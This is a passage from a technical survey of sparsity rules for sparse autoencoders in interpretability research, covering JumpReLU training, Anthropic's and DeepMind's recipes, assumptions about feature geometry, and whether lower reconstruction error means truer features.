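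The substitutes depend on a kernel, which here is a window of width ε centred on the threshold. If u lies inside the window, that is, within ε/2 of θ, the derivatives with respect to θ are

- −1/ε for the step function in the L0 penalty
- −θ/ε for the JumpReLU itself

If u lies outside the window, both are zero.

*Jumping Ahead* justifies these numbers by looking at the expected loss, the average over all possible inputs. Raise θ by a tiny amount δ. On a single input, almost certainly nothing happens. But among all inputs, a share of about p(θ)δ have a pre-activation in the narrow strip that the threshold has just crossed, where p is the probability density of u. On each of those inputs the latent switches off, which removes λ from the penalty and changes the error. The expected loss therefore has a derivative that is generally not zero:

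(E[I | u = θ] − λ) × p(θ), with I = 2θ d·(h − ĥ)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, and E[I | u = θ] is the average of I over inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. On those inputs, the formula counts the latent as half active. If d has length 1 and no other latent overlaps with it, the average is θ², the error from dropping a value of θ. The derivative is then zero at θ = √λ, the hard threshold that the L0 penalty gave earlier.

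Nobody knows the density p, but a batch of inputs can supply an estimate. One counts the inputs whose pre-activations fall in the window and divides by the number of inputs times ε. Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate. Averaging the substitute derivatives over a batch of N inputs gives

(1/Nε) × the sum of (I − λ) over the inputs inside the window

which is the kernel density estimate of the derivative above.

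### Inside and outside the window

Suppose one latent has a threshold of 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.16, so the window runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Assume again that d has length 1 and does not overlap with other latents, and that u would rebuild the latent's part of the input exactly. The batch has four inputs.

| Pre-activation | Latent | Inside the window | I | Contribution, (I − λ)/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
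| 0.44 | off | no | – | 0 |
| 0.46 | off | yes | 0.46 | 3.0 |
| 0.54 | on | yes | 0 | −1.6 |
| 0.56 | on | no | – | 0 |

The average contribution is 0.35. Because it is positive, gradient descent lowers the threshold toward its best value here, √0.16 = 0.4. The inputs at 0.54 and 0.56 each add 0.16 to the loss, but only the one at 0.54 affects the threshold.

Narrowing the window reduces the bias in the threshold but makes the estimate noisier. If pre-activations are evenly spread, the threshold settles at about 0.413 instead of 0.4 when ε is 0.1, while the bias is negligible when ε is 0.001. But with a density of 1 near the threshold, only about four inputs in a batch of 4,096 would fall in a window of width 0.001. The DeepMind team tried several widths and settled on 0.001, for activation vectors scaled to an average squared length of 1. Replacing the rectangular window with a smoother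 kernel made little difference.

The argument about the expected loss covers only the thresholds. In DeepMind's version, the L0 penalty gives the encoder no gradient, so the encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct, as they do under TopK. The team thought this was not necessarily a problem. But raising a latent's bias by 0.01 switches it on for the same inputs as lowering its threshold by 0.01, so the expected loss also depends on the encoder through the jump, and training omits that part of the gradient. Once the threshold has settled, the missing part is zero for the bias but generally not for the encoder's weights.

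### Anthropic's recipe

DeepMind's version had a reputation for being hard to train. In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe that keeps the substitute derivative for the JumpReLU but changes much of the rest. It replaces L0 with

λ Σ tanh(c zᵢ‖dᵢ‖), with c = 4

which is close to the penalty Anthropic had set aside in 2024 because of its frequent latents. Like the earlier version, it pushes weak latents towards zero and hardly touches strong ones.

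Anthropic also passes the estimated gradient to all the parameters instead of only the thresholds. The tanh penalty depends on the latents' values, so it now trains the encoder directly to make codes sparse.

The third change is a small penalty on inactive latents. In the form given by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, it is

λₚ Σ ReLU(θᵢ − uᵢ)‖dᵢ‖

The term is positive whenever a latent's pre-activation is below its threshold, and its gradient moves the two closer until the latent fires again. Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead latents. The coefficient λₚ is only 0.000003 because the term acts on every inactive latent, and most latents are inactive on most inputs. The term makes sense only as an aid to training, because it penalises latents for being inactive even though, under superposition theory, nearly all features should be absent from any given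 input.

The initialization and penalty schedule also give latents time to learn a direction. Anthropic sets the initial biases so that roughly 10,000 latents are active on each input, then raises λ from zero throughout training. This avoids the early penalty that can kill latents trained with an L1 penalty.

Anthropic's recipe sets the window's width, ε, to 2 and scales activation vectors to an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries in each vector. For Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, this makes the window about 40 times as wide as DeepMind's relative to the length of the vectors. The recommended starting threshold is about 1.1, so the window at first runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. A window this wide lets many more inputs contribute to the gradient, but the gradient no longer measures what happens close to the threshold. DeepMind's justification therefore gives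 Anthropic's recipe little support, and Anthropic offered no other derivation.

### The test against BatchTopK

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the recipe independently. They trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens, and compared them over a wide range of L0s. They followed Anthropic's settings except that they kept the learning rate constant and finished raising λ after 100 million tokens. Their main measure was sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a labelled property of a text from only 16 latents.

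BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. When BatchTopK's average L0 is high, its shared threshold may be too low for some latents and still too high for others. Consistent with this, JumpReLU's thresholds varied more across latents as L0 rose. They also point out that gradient descent can coordinate JumpReLU's thresholds with the encoder, whereas BatchTopK's cutoff gets no gradient.

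The test can't separate these explanations. The two methods also differed in their penalty, their treatment of dead latents and their learning rate, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference. The test also doesn't show that Anthropic's changes were necessary, because it didn't include DeepMind's version. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used DeepMind's procedure in *SynthSAEBench*, though again with a much wider window than DeepMind's. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost equally good at detecting the known features in that benchmark at L0s of 20 and 25.

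### Setting k or tuning λ

A researcher who wants 32 active latents can set k to 32. With a penalty, the researcher has to guess λ, train an autoencoder, measure its L0 and often start again. When Gao and colleagues compared TopK with other rules at an L0 of 128, they had to interpolate between autoencoders with other L0 values.

The right λ also doesn't carry over well from one language model to another. To match average L0s of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues used λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Going from 16 to 64 active latents meant dividing λ by 5 on GPT-2 Small and by 20 on Gemma 2 2B. JumpReLU also requires choosing ε, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of autoencoders for the Qwen3 models, lists as an additional setting.

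Later methods have narrowed this gap. *Jumping Ahead* gives an alternative penalty that grows with the squared distance from a desired L0, much like the one *Gemma Scope 2* later used. With λ = 1, the trained autoencoders came close to their targets, with a trade-off curve similar to that of the ordinary L0 penalty. But the targeting can fail under unusual conditions. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a penalty of this kind while adding random noise to the pre-activations. With a target of 256, the average L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, while TopK and BatchTopK kept the average L0 fixed by construction.

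Another solution is to let a program tune λ. The controller in *SynthSAEBench* keeps a running average of L0 and compares it with the target after every batch. It raises λ by at most 0.03% if L0 is too high and lowers λ by at most 0.03% if L0 is too low. When L0 is moving towards the target, the steps shrink to a hundredth of that size so that λ doesn't overshoot. The controller works for both L1 and JumpReLU, and a single training run is enough.

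Tuning λ also has an advantage, because the data still has some influence over L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders by Anthropic's recipe on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. The autoencoders' L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. BatchTopK would have used whatever average the researcher chose, even if it was wrong. But the experiment did not involve superposition, because the 50 features were at right angles to each other in a space of 100 dimensions. Nobody has shown that tuning λ leads to the right L0 in a language model.

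### How much trainability explains

L0's zero gradient is a good explanation of why the first sparse autoencoders for language models did not minimise it directly. L1 needed only standard software, and Conjecture had chosen it because it was simple and could scale.

Trainability explains less well why researchers adopted these methods when they did. Gao and colleagues took TopK from Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, who introduced it for autoencoders in 2013, nine years before Conjecture's report. *Jumping Ahead* traces the JumpReLU function to work from about the same time, and notes that Christos Louizos and colleagues trained networks with an L0 penalty on their weights in 2018. Researchers could have tried these methods from the start. They may have lacked a way to keep latents alive in very large dictionaries until AuxK provided one, but habit and the standing of L1 in sparse coding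 probably mattered too.

Trainability explains the choice among the newer rules less well. Once researchers could train through a discontinuity, they could use the same method for many different penalties, so they needed some other reason to pick one. DeepMind used it for plain L0 and for the squared distance from a chosen L0, and Anthropic used it with tanh. The DeepMind team pointed out that it could also be used for other discontinuous losses.

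Ease of training also affects the choice of encoder. Zhu and colleagues recommend a single-step encoder partly because it is more tractable than solving the sparse coding problem exactly. So even if superposition theory did dictate an L0 penalty, a trained JumpReLU autoencoder would not give the codes that minimise it. Training updates its thresholds with an estimated gradient and its encoder with only part of the true gradient, and the encoder has only one step to separate features whose directions overlap.

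## The case that each rule assumes a different organisation of features

The derivations of L1 and L0 each needed an assumption about how feature values are distributed. Several groups argue more generally that every rule makes assumptions about how a network organises its features, that superposition theory doesn't supply most of these assumptions, and that researchers should pick the rule whose assumptions fit the network.

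### The encoder as a projection

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what the encoder alone assumes. They write about concepts instead of features because a concept need not correspond to a single direction.

An encoder computes pre-activations u and then makes them sparse. Hindupur and colleagues describe the second step as a projection, which replaces u with the nearest point in a set S of allowed codes:

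z = the point in S that minimises ‖z − u‖²

For ReLU, S contains every code without negative entries. For TopK, codes in S must also have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function is a projection onto the corners of a cube.

The encoder also determines where in activation space each latent is active. A ReLU latent is active wherever one weighted sum of the entries of h exceeds a constant, so its active region is a half-space, or everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can be active on exactly the inputs that have a concept only if a flat boundary separates those inputs from the rest.

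With TopK, a latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest. If the biases are zero, doubling h doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so which latents are active depends only on the direction of h. The region where each latent is active is then a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because k is fixed, that each concept takes about the same number of latents to represent.

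This argument does not depend on the sparsity penalty. The regions are half-spaces in both L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, so the framework gives no reason to prefer L1 or L0. Hindupur and colleagues did not analyse BatchTopK, but its fixed threshold after training also produces half-spaces. Of the four rules, only TopK has regions of a different shape.

### Data that breaks the assumptions

To test the flat boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. Each cluster stood for a concept. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because each inner centre lies inside the triangle that the outer centres form.

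A latent's F1 score is 1 when it is active on every point of a cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. The straight boundary doesn't explain the whole shortfall, since a half-plane containing one inner and one outer cluster would score 0.67 on the inner one. TopK did rather poorly on both, although its best latent captured the outer cluster well.

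Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write in a blog post about the work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the geometry its encoder allows. The failure in the experiment was milder. Latents did activate for the inner cluster, but they also activated for other clusters.

Another experiment tested TopK's fixed k on five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had similar total variance, but their points varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU stayed below 20% on nearly all clusters at most settings, because they used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. BatchTopK would probably have adapted too, since it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

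In both experiments, every point belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas superposition theory describes an activation vector as a sum of several features. The results show that the rules can fail on data that doesn't fit the theory, but not which rule is best when the theory holds.

### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder for both kinds of data. SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, gives each latent a learned point wᵢ in activation space and computes

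uᵢ = −β‖h − wᵢ‖²

where β is a learned scale. It then projects u onto the codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. In practice, this means adding the same constant to every pre-activation and setting negative results to zero, with the constant chosen to make the total 1. If β = 1 and the squared distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the constant is 0.85 and the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). If the second distance were 1.5, the constant would be 1.2 and the code (1, 0, 0). The number of active latents therefore varies with the input. SpaDE's latents reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster.

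SpaDE assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another, which suits clusters better than superposition. A second feature moves the activation vector away from where the first feature alone would put it, so a latent that responds only near one point may miss the first feature. Hindupur and colleagues prove that any data with an ordinary sparse code also has a code that sums to 1, after rescaling and adding an all-zero entry to the dictionary, but they don't prove that an encoder based on distances would find that code.

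They also tested the autoencoders on real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents detected parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU did worse and TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. On the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most selective latents for all ten image classes. But the DINOv2 autoencoders had only 200 latents for activation vectors with 768 entries, so they could not have given each feature its own direction if features outnumber dimensions.

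### Tokens as independent draws

The four rules also share an assumption about how the codes of different tokens relate to one another. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, start from the fact that the loss adds up a separate penalty R for each token. If one reads the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior, as in the derivation of L1, the sum becomes a product:

p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

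A joint probability that splits into identical factors describes independent draws from one distribution, so under this prior the code for one word gives no information about the code for the next. Lubana and colleagues reach the same conclusion for TopK and BatchTopK, which have limits instead of a penalty, by rewriting those limits as sums over tokens. The priors do differ within a single token.

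| Rule | Active latents per token under the prior | Values of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | all of them, because an exact zero has probability zero | Laplace |
| TopK | exactly k | uniform |
| BatchTopK | varies, with an average of k | uniform |
| JumpReLU with L0 | varies, with no set average | uniform |

Lubana and colleagues then measured how far activation vectors from two language models depart from independence on ordinary text. The vectors' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data with the same statistics at every position. The preceding 500 tokens could also account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector. Any 500 directions would capture some variance, but random ones in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture only about 22% if the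 variance were spread evenly.

These measurements show that the prior is wrong about language, but a wrong prior does less harm when the data are informative. Each activation vector already contains information from earlier tokens, so a JumpReLU autoencoder can activate more latents late in a text than early on, whatever its prior implies. Only TopK makes this impossible, because it fixes the number of active latents per token.

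Lubana and colleagues built Temporal Feature Analysis to use the context explicitly. It splits each activation vector into a part it can predict from earlier tokens and a new part, and applies TopK or BatchTopK only to the new part. On Gemma 2 2B activations from web text, its error was 0.139, the same as BatchTopK's and slightly below TopK's 0.144. The predictable part followed slow changes in the text much better than ordinary codes did. Its similarity to the slowly changing component of the activations was 0.75 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary autoencoders. In 50 synthetic stories, the method's codes were similar within an event and different across events.

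The method sets no limit on active latents in the predictable part, which makes up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length. It therefore does not use a sparse code for most of what it reconstructs. It still assumes that the new parts of different tokens are independent, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge.

### Neighbouring patches in images

In vision models, the same assumption applies to image patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patches of an image would leave an ordinary autoencoder's loss unchanged, so the loss does not reward a latent for covering a whole staircase rather than scattered bits of it.

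Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, writes the code for patch i as sᵢ + rᵢ, where sᵢ is a smooth part shared with neighbouring patches and rᵢ holds local detail. It adds this term to the loss:

(μ/2) [Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² + κΣ‖rᵢ‖²]

The sums with two indices run over neighbouring pairs, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of each link. The term favours similar smooth parts and different local parts in neighbouring patches. The last sum stops the local parts from growing without limit. The encoder estimates the smooth part from a patch's neighbours and then encodes what is left.

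Mencattini and colleagues tested this on artificial images with known features, in 300 settings for each sparsity rule. Averaged over the rules, the spatial version recovered the features better than the ordinary version in 288 of the 300 settings. The table gives the share of settings in which it did better.

| Rule | Feature recovery | Choice of active latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
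| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| L1 | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four rules improved recovery but worsened reconstruction in every setting, while JumpReLU improved both. The extra term and the two-part code were both new, so the term's own effect is measured against a two-part autoencoder without it. The term raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points in that comparison.

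On DINOv2 activations, the researchers looked for the best detector of each labelled object class and compared its F1 with that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. Adding the spatial assumption raised the relative score for TopK from 57.5 to 65.4. Reconstruction became worse, mostly in fine spatial detail. All four rules improved on every measure of interpretability, so the assumption helped without favouring any of them.

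### Features that fill small subspaces

Superposition theory gives each feature one direction, but some properties, such as the orientation of a curve, need more than one. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activation vectors vary locally in more than k dimensions, an accurate autoencoder with k active latents must switch latents even between nearby vectors, because a fixed set of k directions can cover only k dimensions. A single continuous property can therefore be divided among many latents.

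Fel and colleagues replaced the count of active latents with a count of active blocks in their derivation, and built three autoencoders on that principle. Two keep the k blocks with the largest lengths, and one of these also requires the directions within a block to be at right angles. The third shrinks every block towards zero, as L1 does to single latents.

Fel and colleagues tested the three versions on sums of artificial shapes such as circles, spheres and doughnut surfaces. The versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for TopK. Using groups of directions was not enough by itself, since two other published methods that use groups recovered 71% and 38%. These figures rose to 85% and 88% after the team changed how the methods selected or combined the groups.

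Fel and colleagues compared description lengths for the vision model DINOv3, whose true features are unknown. They counted the bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy, including the bits for naming the active latents, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on naming. Choosing 32 of 32,768 single latents takes about 362 bits, while choosing 8 of 8,192 blocks of four takes about 89. Larger blocks need more bits for values, however, so they don't necessarily shorten the description. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested.

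Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. In the vision network InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation, while ordinary latents each covered a narrow range of orientations.

### Behaviour spread over many directions

Small blocks would not help with a property that spreads over hundreds of directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show that both L1 and TopK lose most of such a property even with a perfect dictionary. They model an activation vector from a passage of reasoning as

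h = av₁ + bg

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over n other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another. The average squared length of g is 1 whatever n is, so its component along each of the n directions has a typical size of 1/√n.

Take a = b = 1 and an L1 penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every value. The cue keeps a value of 0.8. With n = 10, the code retains about 32% of the squared length of the spread-out part. With n = 100, it retains about 1%. For TopK, Ma and colleagues prove that the retained share is at most

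(k/n)(2 log(2n) + 2)

which is about 17% for k = 10 and n = 1,000. They did not analyse JumpReLU, but the same calculation applies. A hard threshold of 0.2 would retain 26% at n = 100, because it does not shrink the values it keeps, and practically nothing at n = 1,000.

Superposition theory also assumes that only a few features are active at once. If reasoning consisted of hundreds of weak contributions, the theory would describe it badly, and switching to another of the four rules would not help.

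Ma and colleagues also tested latents that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these latents, depending on the combination. After further tests with counterexamples written by a language model, the researchers found no latent that reliably tracked reasoning. The result fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because selecting latents by their difference in activity between two kinds of text may favour verbal cues. Reasoning could also be spread over many latents, but the researchers judged each latent separately.

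### Checking the assumptions first

Researchers can check some of these assumptions before training an autoencoder. Mencattini and colleagues found that each patch's neighbours explained more of its activation vector than an equal number of random patches from the same image. Using random patches from the same image separates the effect of position from the effect of belonging to that image. The measurements of intrinsic dimension in language models also don't require an autoencoder.

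Assumptions about the shape of individual concepts are harder to check. For a labelled concept, one can train a linear classifier and see whether a flat boundary works, but researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody has labelled. Fel and colleagues could estimate the dimension of a typical concept only by training autoencoders that already grouped directions into blocks. Their estimate is still some evidence, because the blocks could have used only one dimension or all 16.

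The answer may also depend on the layer. Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable part no longer dominated at about 81% of the depth of a Llama model, and suggested that the assumptions of ordinary autoencoders may be suitable there.

Even a successful check may not settle the choice of rule. All four rules treat tokens as independent, so evidence against independence counts equally against each of them. For the new part of their code, Lubana and colleagues switched from TopK to BatchTopK on Llama because training with TopK was often unstable.

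### Gains on data that match the prior

The synthetic experiments differ in how much they support this case. Fel and colleagues tested their method on sums of low-dimensional shapes, the structure it assumes. Its success shows that training can find such shapes where they exist, which was not guaranteed, but it isn't evidence that networks contain them. The clusters on which ReLU and TopK failed were likewise designed to satisfy SpaDE's assumption.

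Mencattini and colleagues deliberately avoided sampling from their own prior, which makes their test harder. But their generator still combined smooth regions with local details, and the prior assumes both. Testing on artificial images with unrelated neighbouring patches would show how much the prior worsens results when it is wrong.

Gains on real activations are stronger evidence, provided the measure doesn't directly reward the assumption. One score used by Mencattini and colleagues compares codes within and across labelled regions, which is close to what their smoothness term encourages. Even the F1 score for object classes somewhat favours continuous latents, because people label objects as continuous areas.

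The description lengths for DINOv3 don't depend on labels or artificial data, so they are better evidence that blocks suit that network. But they don't favour a particular sparsity rule, because blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions whether Fel and colleagues selected the blocks by a fixed count or by shrinkage.

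## Whether a better trade-off curve means truer features

Choosing a sparsity rule by its trade-off curve makes sense if lower error at a given L0 means that the latents match the network's features better. Researchers who pick the rule with the best curve would then end up close to what a correct theory would have recommended, so the lack of a derivation would matter little. If lower error doesn't imply a better match, the curves can't replace a derivation. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so most of the evidence on whether it does comes from artificial data.

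### When the true dictionary has the higher error

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained BatchTopK autoencoders on their artificial data with 50 features. On average, 11 features were active at once. The most common feature was active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. Because of random correlations, some features tended to occur together and others tended not to.

With an average L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

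Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder by hand from the true directions and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with the mixed latents. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much of the variance as the true dictionary, though their latents hardly resembled the features. Anyone comparing the trained autoencoders with the true dictionary by their trade-off curves would reject the true dictionary at every L0 below 11.

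A smaller experiment shows the mixing more clearly. It had five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8, just below that average. Training moved it away from the correct dictionary by adding some of the first feature's direction to each of the other four latents. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, training added a negative amount of its direction to those latents. Most topics in language rarely occur together, so this negative mixing could be widespread. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of the Harry Potter direction.

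### Two features and one latent at a time

A case with two features shows why mixing lowers the error. Features A and B have orthogonal unit directions, and each has strength 1 when present. Only A is present on 20% of inputs, only B on 20%, both on 20%, and neither on the remaining 40%. The autoencoder has two latents and uses TopK with k = 1.

With the true dictionary, the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs inputs that contain only A or only B. When both are present, it has to drop one, which gives an error of 1. The average error is 0.20.

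Now turn the second latent's direction from B towards A by an angle θ, and leave the first latent alone. When only B is present, the error rises from 0 to sin²θ. When both are present, the second latent has the larger pre-activation and captures part of each feature, so the error falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. The best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × P(both) / P(B alone)

Here that gives an angle of about 32 degrees, so the second latent has a cosine of 0.85 with B and 0.53 with A. The average error is 0.076, well under half the true dictionary's error.

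| Latents allowed per input | Error with the true dictionary | Error with the mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.055 |

With two latents allowed, the true dictionary reconstructs the data better than the mixed one, which still can't rebuild B alone because it would need a negative amount of A. The amount of mixing depends on how often A accompanies B. If that happened only 1% of the time, the formula would give a best angle of about 0.6 degrees, which is too small to notice.

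### Which rules this affects

Sparsity penalties create a similar incentive to give a common combination its own latent, and the incentive is stronger under L0 than under L1. When A and B are both present, the penalty for using separate latents is 2λ under either L1 or L0. For a single latent pointing midway between them, the penalty is 1.41λ under L1 and λ under L0.

Till (2024) had made this argument about L1 in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. Suppose an autoencoder has three latents for three features, two of which are common and often occur together. The third latent may learn the combination of those two instead of the third feature, if the third feature is so rare that the reduction in the L1 penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. More latents would not necessarily help, because the autoencoder could use them for further combinations in different proportions.

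Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, but they point out that every rule requires choosing L0, either through k or a sparsity coefficient. JumpReLU showed the same mixing when its L0 was wrong. TopK's fixed limit should add to the problem even at k = 11.

The L0 at the start of training also matters. BatchTopK learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11. This is a reason to start with many active latents, as Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe does.

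Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 in language models using a measure that doesn't require known features. They projected activation vectors onto the dictionary directions. If each latent matches one feature, most projections should be near zero, because most features are absent from any given input. Latents that mix features give larger projections. In the artificial data, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. The autoencoders also did best at sparse probing, the test with simple classifiers, at roughly that L0.

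If an L0 of 200 is about right, then most of the published comparisons between rules, which used L0s from 16 to about 150, were made in a range where an autoencoder can lower its error by mixing features. The estimate is indirect, though. In one layer of Gemma, the measure stayed nearly flat over a long range of higher L0s, so it indicated a lower limit more clearly than a best value. The artificial data also had no superposition, so the experiment shows only the effect of correlation.

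### The price of unmixed latents

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, stated this conflict as a theorem. Their "rate" is the average L0, and their "distortion" is the squared error. They also measure mixing, which is 1 minus a latent's largest squared cosine with any true feature, averaged over the latents. A latent that points exactly along one feature scores 0. In the example above, the two latents score 0 and 0.28, for an average of 0.14.

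Their general theorem concerns the lowest L0 that any autoencoder of a given kind can reach while keeping both its error and its mixing below chosen limits. Tightening the limit on mixing can never reduce this L0, because a stricter limit can only shrink the set of autoencoders to choose from. That is the whole proof, and it would work for any other property one might require of an autoencoder. The theorem also allows this L0 to stay the same when the limit is tightened.

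A second theorem gives the size of the cost under stronger assumptions. The features are at right angles, each has strength 1 when present, and every latent stands for a simple sum of features. For an autoencoder without mixing, it then follows that

error + L0 = average number of features present

In an unmixed autoencoder, each feature that is present either activates a latent, which adds 1 to L0, or is missed, which adds 1 to the error. L0 and the error therefore sum to the number of features present. Suppose two features are present on average, and the autoencoder lacks a latent for one that is present 40% of the time. Its error is 0.4 and its L0 is 1.6. If a mixed autoencoder's error and L0 sum to less than 2, an unmixed one can match its error only with a higher L0.

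Mencattini and colleagues also worked out when mixing features in one latent reduces error, for a case with three features, two latents and k = 2. Suppose the best unmixed autoencoder has latents for feature j and one other feature, but none for feature i. Replacing the latent for j with one for "i and j together" removes an error whenever both are present and adds one whenever j is present without i. The joint latent therefore lowers the total error exactly when i accompanies j more than half the time.

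From this they argue that the relevant factor is how often features occur together, not whether they are correlated. Their condition can hold for independent features. If the three features are independent and each present 70% of the time, i accompanies j 70% of the time. But superposition theory assumes that features are rare. A feature present on 1% of inputs can accompany another more than half the time only if the two are strongly correlated, so the two explanations nearly coincide for sparse data.

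In their main experiment, the researchers placed 20 features in six dimensions and trained TopK autoencoders with k from 1 to 8, adding a penalty on mixing. Less mixing came with a higher error at the same k, or a higher L0 at the same error. These features could not all be at right angles, so the pattern doesn't depend on features being orthogonal. In another run, an autoencoder's latents began nearly unmixed and rotated into mixtures as its error fell.

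Mencattini and colleagues infer that reducing mixing without increasing the error requires different training data, not a different architecture. The theorems don't establish this, because they only compare autoencoders within one fixed class. A wider dictionary or a better encoder changes the class and could lower both the error and the mixing.

### L1 and TopK on features in superposition

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared two rules directly on features in superposition. Bal trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to store 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature zero 95% of the time. The model kept 22 and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's activation vectors, three times for each setting, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity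 of at least 0.90 with it.

| Rule | Average L0 | Squared error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Near an L0 of 4, the rule with the lower error also recovered more features, as expected if a better trade-off curve means truer features. At higher L0s, TopK's error was about five to ten times lower than L1's, but it recovered no more features. Raising TopK's k from 4 to 13 cut its error by a factor of more than 30 and made it recover far fewer features.

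The collapse may not be reliable. When Bal repeated the experiment with settings that make results exactly reproducible, a single autoencoder with k = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features. On average only about 1.6 of the 32 features were active, so even k = 4 was above the true number. The result with k = 13 fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that too high an L0 also produces wrong latents, but it is not the main evidence for that finding.

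Bal also tested whether the matching latents responded to their features. Even with k = 4, two of the 22 features never activated their matching latents. The toy model had stored each of these two in the direction opposite to another feature, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for each pair. Bal's measure ignored the sign of the cosine, so a single latent counted as recovering both features in a pair, although it was active for only one of them. A dictionary can therefore score perfectly on this measure even when some features never activate their matching latents.

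Shrinkage also complicates the comparison of errors, because correcting for it can change which method has the lower error without changing the dictionary. When Bal repeated Gao and colleagues' refitting test at an L0 of about 4, the error fell by 91% for L1 and by 65% for TopK. Applying those reductions to the averages in the table would give L1 the lower error, at about 0.0013 against 0.0037 for TopK, although L1's dictionary had recovered fewer features.

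### Near-perfect reconstruction without the features

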